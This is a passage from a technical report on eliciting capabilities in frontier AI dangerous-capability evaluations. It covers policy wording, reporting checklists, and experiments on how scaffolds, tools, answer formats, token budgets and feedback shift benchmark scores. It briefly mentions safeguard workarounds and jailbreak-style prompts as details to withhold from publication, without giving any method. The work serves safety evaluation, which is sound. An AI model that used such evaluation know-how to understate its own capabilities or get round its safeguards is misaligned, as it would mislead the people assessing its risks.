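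Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, sets no standard for elicitation in its operative text and mentions the term only in the changelog. Anthropic now promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to publish Risk Reports every three to six months that document its evaluations and their results. To comply with a state law, it also publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. Readers have to look in such documents to find the target for a particular test, because the scaling policy no longer specifies it.

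The general wording is useful because a rule that prescribes a particular prompting method could soon force evaluators to use an inferior one. But general wording also makes lapses harder for outsiders to spot. In October 2024, when its rules were still more specific, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as picking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. Its policy page still includes that finding, along with its judgement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low (Anthropic, 2026).

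OpenAI's adversary-based standard, described earlier, may change as the company rewrites its framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Google DeepMind's policy among seven with provisions on elicitation. It also counts Anthropic's, but based on a version that has since been replaced, so the count is a poor guide to any company's current wording. Someone judging a safety claim should ask for the framework version that applied on the day of each test.

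### A record for every run

Once the target is fixed, the evaluator can compare each benchmark run and anchor study with it. The table shows this comparison for model M, with invented details. The claim is about a person without laboratory experience who can install a publicly available agent.

| Item | Target | Benchmark run | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Any version of M on sale this year | March version, tested in April | March version for four weeks, then the May update |
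| Reasoning mode | On, highest setting | On, highest setting | Participants' choice, not logged |
| Safeguards | On, but public workarounds succeed | Helpful-only version | On, with occasional refusals |
| Scaffold | Best free agent | Company's own agent | Chat window |
| Tools | Web search, Python, DNA software | Web search, Python, DNA software | Web search |
| Information supplied | Anything public | Question and photographs | Task goal and the open internet |
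| Prompting effort | A few evenings | Two engineers for three weeks | Whatever participants tried |
| Attempts | As many as eight weeks allow | One answer per question | Median of two |
| Feedback | Bench results, with photographs | Error messages, no score | Bench results, rarely described to M |
| Tokens | 5 million a week | Limit of 10 million per question, median use 900,000 | Median use 40,000 a week |
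| Hours | 20 a week for eight weeks | No human time during the runs | 12 a week for eight weeks |
| User skill and training | No laboratory experience, can install software | No user | No laboratory experience, one afternoon's training |

The evaluator can then mark each entry as below the target, on it, above it or unknown. The trial is below the target on safeguards, scaffold, tools, feedback, tokens and hours, and each of these shortfalls increases v. It is slightly above on training. The benchmark run is above the target on prompting effort and probably on scaffold, which lowers u. Nobody knows how often the participants turned reasoning on, so the evaluator should mark that entry as unknown rather than fill in the product's default setting, which would be a guess.

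The marks show the direction of each departure but not its size, so adding them up would be a mistake. One missing tool might matter more than five other differences together, or not at all if the model can write the tool for itself. Measuring the sizes takes experiments, and the evaluator can use the record to choose which ones to run and to see which conditions a matched rerun would have to change.

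A few habits make the record more useful:

- **Write down use as well as limits.** A limit of 10 million tokens says little if the model stopped after 900,000. If most runs hit the limit, a larger one might have raised the score.
- **Note changes to the test itself.** McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory protocols, into one with open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but scores from the two versions don't belong on the same axis.
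- **Keep a separate record for each model and test.** Five calibration models need ten records, and the new model's benchmark run needs an eleventh. A single description of "our standard set-up" hides the differences between models that tilt the fitted line.
- **Save the transcripts.** Someone can count tokens, refusals and tool calls from a log years later, but can't recover them from a table of scores. In human trials the conditions also shift while the study runs, so the log needs dates.

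Evaluators can fill in most of the prompting entry from their working notes. The AI Security Institute's checklist covers whether evaluators have fixed egregious failures, used external tools appropriately and tried all the prompting techniques that might help. A calibration should record which of these steps evaluators took for each test, since an anchor study may have skipped all of them.

### How often the facts are missing

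An evaluator who relies on other people's results will often find these entries blank. For the September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor found 18,574 eligible academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18.4 per cent gave the evaluation date. Among those on reasoning models, 21.2 per cent disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. In abstracts the figure was 2.2 per cent.

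A missing date is a problem because companies update models under the same name, and because an evaluator can't otherwise tell which tools and scaffolds existed at the time. Missing dates also make the literature hard to study. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the typical paper in the audit tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the typical gap was 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful, or the researchers' estimated dates for the other papers may have inflated the overall gap.

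Papers in such fields are not safety tests, and company reports may be better or worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how openly developers describe their models. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 over two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index, as cited in the audit.

*Frontier Lag* also illustrates why small omissions matter. If nine features of a test each keep 95 per cent of a model's performance, and their effects multiply, 63 per cent remains. At 90 per cent each, 39 per cent remains. These figures are not forecasts, because the effects of real features overlap and sometimes offset one another. A second illustration uses published scores and ends with about 12 per cent of the best performance, but four of its steps also change the model. The scaffold step, for example, also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its figure of 0.53 mixes the scaffold's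 effect with a difference in capability, as a mismatched calibration does. The paper discloses the model changes, so readers can discount the figure.

### VERSIO-AI and STREAM

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist based on the configuration of the tested system, to improve reporting. Their audit treats reasoning modes, tools, scaffolding, sampling temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and prompt design as parts of that configuration. They want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure. Version 1.2 is still a candidate, published for comment.

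VERSIO-AI is mainly for evaluations of a named model on an applied task that involve neither a statistical prediction model nor a randomised trial. A calibration has a prediction model and often uses randomised trials. The researchers intend the checklist to supplement existing standards, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, so an evaluator could attach its items to the report of an uplift study. The benchmark run and the uplift study would then both be well described, but somebody would still have to choose the target, compare the two descriptions and judge the differences. The checklist also records only what researchers disclose, so it can't establish whether an undisclosed setting would have changed the result.

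STREAM is closer to the subject, because McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Three of its questions concern elicitation directly: whether a report gives the exact model version, whether it says which safeguards were active and how the evaluators adapted their elicitation, and whether it describes the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". Other questions cover the number of runs, results under alternative conditions, and how the evaluators elicited the performance of any human comparison group. A report should also state what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a calibration would inform that threshold.

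For this purpose, the main weakness of STREAM's summary checklist is that a single question about techniques covers scaffold, tools, tokens, attempts and feedback. Two reports could satisfy it while describing different things, so an evaluator couldn't match them entry by entry. The standard includes a question about which threat model a test is relevant to, but no separate question about whether the elicitation matched what the attacker in that threat model could do. It mainly covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance for human uplift studies, so the anchor half of the record, including how much the participants used the model and how well they had learned to use it, gets the least attention.

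Some entries shouldn't be public. A prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, or a scaffold that makes it much better at planning an attack, would help would-be attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the published report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The same arrangement would let an outside reviewer check a calibration's full record while readers see only the marks for below, on or above the target.

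## Measuring the effect of scaffolds, tools and prompting

A bridging run between two scaffolds shows how much the choice of scaffold changes one model's score. A calibration uses several models, so the evaluator also needs to know whether the effect is the same for all of them.

### Crossed experiments

In a *crossed* experiment, every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. Suppose model A scores 40 per cent in a simple scaffold and 50 in an elaborate one, while model B scores 60 and 80. The elaborate scaffold adds about 0.4 logits for A and 1.0 for B. The average of the two, 0.7, is the scaffold's main effect, and the difference between them, 0.6, is the *scaffold-by-model interaction*. If every model, old and new, ran in the simple scaffold, the main effect would cancel like any constant shortfall, but the interaction would still change the slope of the fitted line or scatter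 the points around it.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) compares scaffolds, also called harnesses, on medical tasks. It keeps the tasks, model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds the same. Each scaffold keeps its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules, so the comparison measures the effect of each scaffold as a whole.

To learn which part of the setup matters, researchers have to change one part at a time. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) did this by adding components to a minimal coding scaffold and testing it on ProgramBench, where a model writes an entire program from scratch. For Qwen3.7-Max, dedicated file-handling tools raised the score by 4.6 points, and helper agents designed for the task raised it by 5.9. Compressing the model's history lowered it by 4.9. A scaffold with all the components gained 7.4 points, less than the sum of the separate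 gains from the tools and helper agents. An evaluator therefore can't measure each difference separately and add up the results.

Repeated attempts with the same setup show how much a score varies. The analysis should treat each question as a unit, because attempts at the same question are not independent observations.

Using the same tasks in every scaffold also means that far fewer tasks are needed. *Harness or Model?* (2026) ran 256 coding tasks once with Claude Opus 4.8 and once with GPT-5.5, each in its own company's scaffold. The two got the same result on 91 per cent of them. With that much agreement, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 4.4 for separate sets of 256 tasks. The main runs then used about 120 tasks, chosen to favour those on which the two had disagreed. Such tasks are informative, but average scores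 on them don't carry over to the full benchmark.

Estimating the interaction takes more data than estimating a single scaffold effect to the same precision, because the interaction is a difference between two differences and has roughly twice the sampling variance.

### Five models in three scaffolds

Starace's June 2026 GAIA experiment follows this design, with hypotheses registered in advance, and compares three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between taking an action and reading the result. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third checks the answer. In Planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) each attempted 53 easier Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times in every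 scaffold. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 22 | 3 |
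| Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 4 |

Starace tested whether scaffolds affect all models equally, using a logistic regression that accounted for question difficulty, and clearly rejected that hypothesis (chi-squared of 83 on 8 degrees of freedom, or 122 without the spoiled runs). Without those runs, and with both levels combined, moving from ReAct to planner-then-executor raised Opus's log-odds of success by about 1.3 and lowered Haiku's by about 0.8.

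Starace rejected the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, because Opus had the largest gap at Level 2. That conclusion depends heavily on ReAct, which had a web browser instead of the planning scaffolds' search tool and lacked their text editor. Starace acknowledges that the fair test of structure is between the two planning scaffolds, which shared tools. Between those two, the Level 2 gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, much as predicted. At Level 1 the gaps are 25, 1 and 3 points. Gemini, a strong model with an 11-point gap, fits the prediction less well.

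The 28-point difference still matters for calibration, because benchmark runs and anchor studies often differ in both tools and structure. But it is poor evidence that structure alone matters more for stronger models.

The software fault also makes the size of the gap uncertain. Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read, which spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models in the planning scaffolds. Opus's gap at Level 2 is 28 points if those runs are excluded and 14 if they count as failures. Excluding them assumes that they would have gone as well as the unaffected runs. But the fault occurred when the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the model's history, which suggests that the runs were long and perhaps that the questions were hard. The true gap may lie between the two figures.

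Starace also ran every model with reasoning mode off, although the registered plan had it on, because reasoning costs had varied unpredictably in a pilot. Reasoning may provide some of the same benefit as a planning step, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on.

The gap between the best and worst of the three scaffold scores can mislead in two ways. It can never be negative, so chance alone produces a positive gap. For GPT-5.5, the 95 per cent interval for the Level 2 gap runs from 2 to 13 points, yet no pair of scaffolds differs significantly. The choice of scale can also change which model looks more sensitive to the scaffold. If the spoiled runs count as failures, Haiku has the larger Level 2 gap in points (20 against Gemini's 17), but Gemini has the larger gap in logits (1.0 against 0.9).

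### METR's smaller differences

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Some readers suspected that models performed worse in METR's general-purpose scaffolds than in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions at every step and other copies rate them.

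METR then used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results, to check how stable each comparison was. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, which suggests it may have done worse, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

These percentages indicate the direction of a difference but not its size. A figure near 50 could come from two scaffolds that perform almost identically or from data too noisy to separate them, and METR concluded only that the choice of scaffold made no huge difference. METR also quadrupled the token budget for Opus in Claude Code, which barely changed the result. It acknowledged that GPT-5-Codex might suit the Codex scaffold better than GPT-5 did. It doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling could matter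 to a safety claim.

Starace's 28-point gap and METR's near-tie can both be right. GAIA questions often depend on finding information on the web, so changing the web tools can affect scores a lot. METR's tasks are largely technical work that an agent can do from a command line, which all four scaffolds provided. METR also compared the commercial products with good baselines, using ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Its preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better in that scaffold than in the other. Starace's gap is between the best and worst of three scaffolds that nobody had tuned for the models. Where the tools matched, Starace's Opus results agree with METR's.

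Claude Code and Codex are also designed mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user. These products' advantages could reappear in an anchor study with human participants, so METR's result doesn't justify treating Claude Code and a chat window as equivalent in a laboratory trial.

### Changes in ranking

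Zhang and colleagues reported in September 2026 that average reward on τ-bench shifted by up to 0.267 between scaffolds, but they found that none of their tests was significant and that the noise was about as large as the spread. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last of three models in another. Each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks and one attempt per task, so 0.267 amounts to four tasks. If the runs were independent and about half succeeded, the standard error of a difference between two scaffolds would be about 0.18, and 0.267 is the largest of many such differences.

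Later studies also found changes in ranking. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model and scaffold, and found that both the ranking of models and the best scaffold for each model depended on the kind of task. That study counted one run per task and didn't fully match tools or budgets, so the differences it found can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

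### Answer format and wording

Many benchmarks that are cheap to run use multiple-choice questions, but a model working in a laboratory or on a computer network doesn't get a list of options. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how this difference affects scores by giving five models 220 matched questions in both formats. Open-ended answers scored about 5 points higher on a test of social bias and 20 points higher on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They scored 9 points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test included for comparison. Software graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the gaps can't be attributed to format alone.

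The MMLU result is the most relevant to capability benchmarks. All five models lost between 7 and 11 points without the answer options, so the shortfall was nearly constant and mostly cancels out when models are compared. The shortfall was far from constant for sycophancy, where the format changed GPT-5.2's score by 3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 33, and the two models swapped places at the top of the ranking.

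Gringras's main experiment tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored responses. On average across the benchmarks, ReAct and a scaffold with a critic each lowered measured safety by less than one point. Gringras had set a margin of 2 points in advance and confirmed that the 90 per cent intervals lay inside it. An evaluator who wants to treat two scaffolds as interchangeable needs this kind of *equivalence test*, because a non-significant difference may reflect too little data. However, only four of the twelve comparisons between a scaffold and the direct method on a single benchmark passed this test.

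A scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Most of the copies did not receive the answer options. When Gringras restored the options, four models recovered 40 to 91 per cent of their losses on two of the benchmarks, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Changing a scaffold can therefore change the format of the test without the evaluator noticing.

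The effect of prompt wording alone also varied by model. In another experiment, Gringras kept the sequence of calls the same but made the instructions to check for bias more aggressive. Accuracy on the bias test fell by 2 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22 points for Mistral Large 2.

Scaffolds explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in Gringras's results, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds can still matter for a particular model, because opposite effects cancel out in such a figure. On the sycophancy test, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19.

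### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Experiments on newer models have had mixed results. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models, including GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, in seven scaffolds on 274 everyday work tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). Part of this correlation is a statistical artifact, because a very low score in one scaffold both lowers a model's average and widens its spread.

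The results were less reassuring when only complete success counted, which is the measure that matters for many dangerous tasks. A partly assembled virus, for example, cannot infect anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but the share of tasks it fully completed ranged from 23 to 32 per cent depending on the scaffold. This is weak evidence of a scaffold effect, because each combination had only one run per task and chance alone could produce a range of up to about 7 points among seven scaffolds. GLM-5.3's range of 13.5 points is harder to attribute to chance.

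Hu and colleagues compared a minimal scaffold with a full coding product, OpenCode, using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. When the task was to fix a reported bug, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the advantage was small for the weakest and strongest models and larger for those in between. On the longer, more open-ended tasks in ProgramBench and GitTaskBench, only the stronger models consistently benefited from OpenCode. These comparisons used 70 and 54 tasks, with reasoning mode off. *It's Not the Capability* (2026), which covered 432 runs, likewise found that sensitivity to the scaffold did not decline steadily as models got stronger. The leading chat model in that study did better with a light scaffold, while the leading reasoning model did better with a strict one.

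A plausible explanation is that a strong model can do routine tasks in almost any scaffold, but only a strong model can make use of a good scaffold on long, open-ended tasks. Anchor studies usually consist of such tasks, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a scaffold difference matters less because the new model is stronger.

### What to assume about an unmeasured difference

Guesses about which scaffold will do better are unreliable. Starace predicted that planning first would help with questions about documents, and it didn't, although only 16 questions tested this. METR's sceptics wrongly expected the commercial products to do much better.

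Rough bounds on the size of a difference are easier to set. At the high end, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a scaffold built automatically for four benchmarks, including tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to about 0.76, enough to beat unscaffolded GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks. The table converts this and other results to logits. The conversions are approximate, partly because some benchmarks give partial credit.

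| Difference between the set-ups | Evidence | Size in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Same tools, different structure, four stronger models | Starace, Level 2 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Same tools, different structure, weakest model | Starace, Level 2 | 1.2 |
| Best and worst of seven published scaffolds, nine models | Yao and colleagues | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Minimal scaffold and full coding product, two strong models | Hu and colleagues | 0.3 to 0.4 |
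| Different structure and different web tools, Opus 4.7 | Starace, Level 2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| No scaffold and a purpose-built one | *AI4AI at Test-Time* | 1.2 |
| Model calls tools that the scaffold lacks | Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | 1.7 |

The last row shows a spurious bottleneck. In a scaffold called Goose, Qwen3.8-27B kept requesting a file-reading command that didn't exist, while other models read the files through the command line. Evaluators don't need to allow for such failures in advance, because they can find them in the transcripts and fix them.

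An allowance of 0.7 logits in either direction seems reasonable for a strong model in two competent scaffolds with the same tools. If the calibration predicts a 10 per cent success rate and each logit on the benchmark corresponds to one in the anchor study, that gives a range of 5 to 18 per cent. But developers mostly make inability claims about weaker models, and using the 1.2 logits found for Haiku would raise the upper end to about 26 per cent. If the tools differ too, an allowance of 1.4 logits would raise it to 31 per cent. None of these experiments involved weapons or attacks on real networks, where the effects could be larger or smaller.

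The allowance for set-up differences should raise the predicted risk whenever the new model may have had the poorer set-up, but a mere suspicion that it had the better one shouldn't lower the prediction. This allowance will often be too wide to support a claim of inability, whereas a paired bridging run on about 250 tasks could measure the benchmark difference to within roughly 4 points.

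## Measuring the effect of token and time budgets

A model that fails a task may lack the capability, or it may have run out of tokens or time. Evaluators can often tell which by letting runs continue far beyond the usual limit and recording when each success happens.

### Reading a score at any budget

McFadyen and colleagues record two numbers for each run: the score the model finally earned, s, and how many tokens it had used when it first earned that score, κ (kappa). On a pass-or-fail task, s is 1 if any answer the model submitted was correct and 0 otherwise. The average score at a budget of t tokens is then

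y(t) = (sum of s over all runs with κ ≤ t) / (total number of runs)

Plotting the success rate against the token budget gives a performance curve. Suppose ten runs are each capped at 10 million tokens, and six succeed, after 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 2, 4 and 8 million. The curve is at 30 per cent for a budget of 1 million tokens, 50 per cent for 5 million and 60 per cent for 10 million. An evaluator comparing this model with one tested at 1 million tokens would use the 30 per cent figure. Runs capped at 1 million tokens can't provide the success rate at 10 million, because those stopped at the cap might have succeeded later.

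The reading at 1 million is approximate, since a model that knows its budget is small may submit an answer sooner. The curve also can't fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one, although in practice a model that keeps working sometimes abandons a correct answer.

To see whether a larger cap might have raised the score further, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

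g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

The slope in the example is 10 / log10(2), or about 33 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. All of it comes from the one run that succeeded after 8 million tokens, and with so few runs, that is weak evidence of a trend.

The researchers set a strict standard by calling anything below 1 point per tenfold increase "weak remaining growth". They ran 86 Terminal-Bench tasks five times each per condition, and two late successes among those 430 runs would be enough to raise the slope, g, to about 1.5. A slope slightly above 1 is therefore poor evidence that much capability remains hidden.

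A flat curve can also have more than one cause. The curves for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones, AISI's cyber range. Sonnet had apparently got as far as it could, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

### The design of AISI's experiment

The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same ReAct scaffold on Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath, HealthBench, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering problems. Each model made five independent attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. The researchers added earlier results from The Last Ones and the hacking puzzles, which were run on a partly different set of models.

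Each run on the main benchmarks had a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. This *context compaction* lets a run continue after the model has filled its context window (the amount of text it can read at once). A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but to prevent endless repetition, the run ended when a separate language model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

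In the condition without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the condition with feedback, it received a correct or incorrect verdict, or a partial score on HealthBench, and the run ended once an answer was fully correct.

These methods are simple and not tailored to any benchmark. The researchers regard the results as a lower bound on what more inventive ways of using tokens could achieve.

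### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows how much the average score rose between a typical published budget and the study's cap, with both feedback conditions combined. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
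| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two large gains are each about half a logit. The FrontierMath figure is unreliable because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, and the gain is equivalent to solving between one and two more of them. Newer models may also have seen some of those problems in training.

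Terminal-Bench appears insensitive to the token budget mainly because the study increased that budget so little. Per tenfold increase, its scores rose almost as fast as those on FrontierMath. The "typical" budget of 7.3 million tokens is also generous. Terminal-Bench limits clock time instead of tokens, and the researchers converted its longest limit, 3.3 hours, although the median is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, starts from a lower budget and reports that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. The result for HealthBench is clearer, since multiplying the budget by more than 600 barely changed the scores.

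An evaluator using published scores may not know which part of the curve they come from. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these five benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit.

### Why a fixed budget can hide more of a newer model's capability

The later models in the study solved tasks that the earlier ones never solved. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking puzzles, these gains were mostly on the harder tasks. Hard tasks tend to need more tokens, so a tight token cap cuts off attempts at the tasks where newer models have gained the most. In AISI's hacking suite, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

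But on four of six benchmarks, newer models also needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they solved, so they can do more with the same budget. Which of these opposing effects is larger depends on the benchmark.

When a small budget lowers newer models' scores more than older models', a calibration fitted to those scores across several generations has too steep a slope, as in the earlier example with four models. Its prediction for the next model tested at that budget is right only if that model loses as much as the pattern implies.

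Before any anchor study of a new model exists, the evaluator can use performance curves to check whether the small-budget calibration will underestimate the model. The evaluator runs the model at the large cap, reads its score at both the small and large budgets, and compares the gain with the older models' gains. If the new model gains much more than the older models' pattern suggests, the small-budget calibration will underestimate it, and the evaluator should refit the calibration line using the large-budget scores.

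Limits on the number of answers may have the opposite effect from tight token budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, repeated submission tended to help newer models less, because they solved more tasks on the first try. This pattern rests on only six models. A benchmark that accepts one answer therefore lowers older models' scores more, which would make the fitted line too flat. If the benchmark also has a tight token budget, the two distortions partly cancel, but they may differ in size.

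### Correctness feedback is a separate condition

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission raised scores by 25.2 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Scores started at about 24 per cent in both cases and ended near 50 per cent with feedback and 33 per cent without. The gap between the final scores is about 0.7 logits, the same as the allowance suggested earlier for a strong model in two competent scaffolds with the same tools.

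More tokens would not have closed the gap. On this benchmark, 98 per cent of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 2 per cent because it had used up its budget. Telling the model that an answer was wrong led it to keep looking.

The effect was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The model can run code there, so it already gets some feedback. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success.

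Whether a test should include feedback depends on the target conditions. An attacker usually finds out straight away whether a stolen password works, so the feedback in all the hacking tests is fairly realistic. A novice growing cells may wait days for a result and then misread it. If the benchmark runs for a laboratory calibration included correctness feedback, their scores are probably too high for that novice, and the evaluator should use the curve measured without feedback.

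Even the condition without feedback gives the model some help that a user wouldn't have. The scoring software counts a run as a success if any submitted answer was correct, whereas a user without an answer key would have to choose one. Counting only the first or only the last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. A small pilot suggests that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by picking the best answer.

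Splitting the token budget of one long run among ten shorter, independent runs, and counting a success if any run succeeded, raised the average result from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, where the researchers counted any score above the median as a success, the result rose from 50 to 78 per cent. The other benchmarks gained 3 to 6 points. HealthBench's curve is nearly flat for a single long run, but its results improve much more with fresh starts, so a flat curve doesn't show that the evaluator has drawn out everything the model can do.

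### Time horizons at different budgets

Time horizons also depend on the budget. AISI's time horizon for hacking requires an 80 per cent success rate rather than 50 per cent. AISI said it originally capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understates what the leading models can do. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes another reason for the cap, which is that success rates would otherwise be too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

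The July publication also gives estimates for a budget of 50 million tokens. With this larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

Separate work by Lyptus Research also found longer horizons with larger token budgets. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. If horizons grow as a power of the token budget, each doubling of the budget lengthened them by about 50 to 70 per cent in all these cases.

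For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in horizons is also about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the small budget, they would double roughly every three months at the large one. An evaluator who extends the small-budget trend to predict next year's models would therefore underestimate them by more each month.

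METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, each with a token and time limit, followed by a check that the model had enough tokens. This should come closer to a model's full capability than a small fixed cap does. But each generation of models may need more tokens than the last, so evaluators who want matched budgets still need the token counts. METR also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI's estimate for the leading models at 50 million tokens, on a different set of tasks, is already close to 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

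### Comparing tokens with human hours

Benchmark budgets are usually set in tokens and human trial budgets in hours. A time horizon cannot be used to convert between the two, because it measures only how long people need for a task. METR notes that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a human expert takes. The relation was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so an agent needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions.

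The rule of thumb implies that token use grows much faster than the exponent suggests. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of 1 the tokens would also grow 2,400-fold, but going from thousands to billions is closer to a millionfold increase. AISI says the variation around the trend is significant and the detailed work is still to come. The plot also excludes tasks that no agent solved, which may need the most tokens.

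The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

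Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

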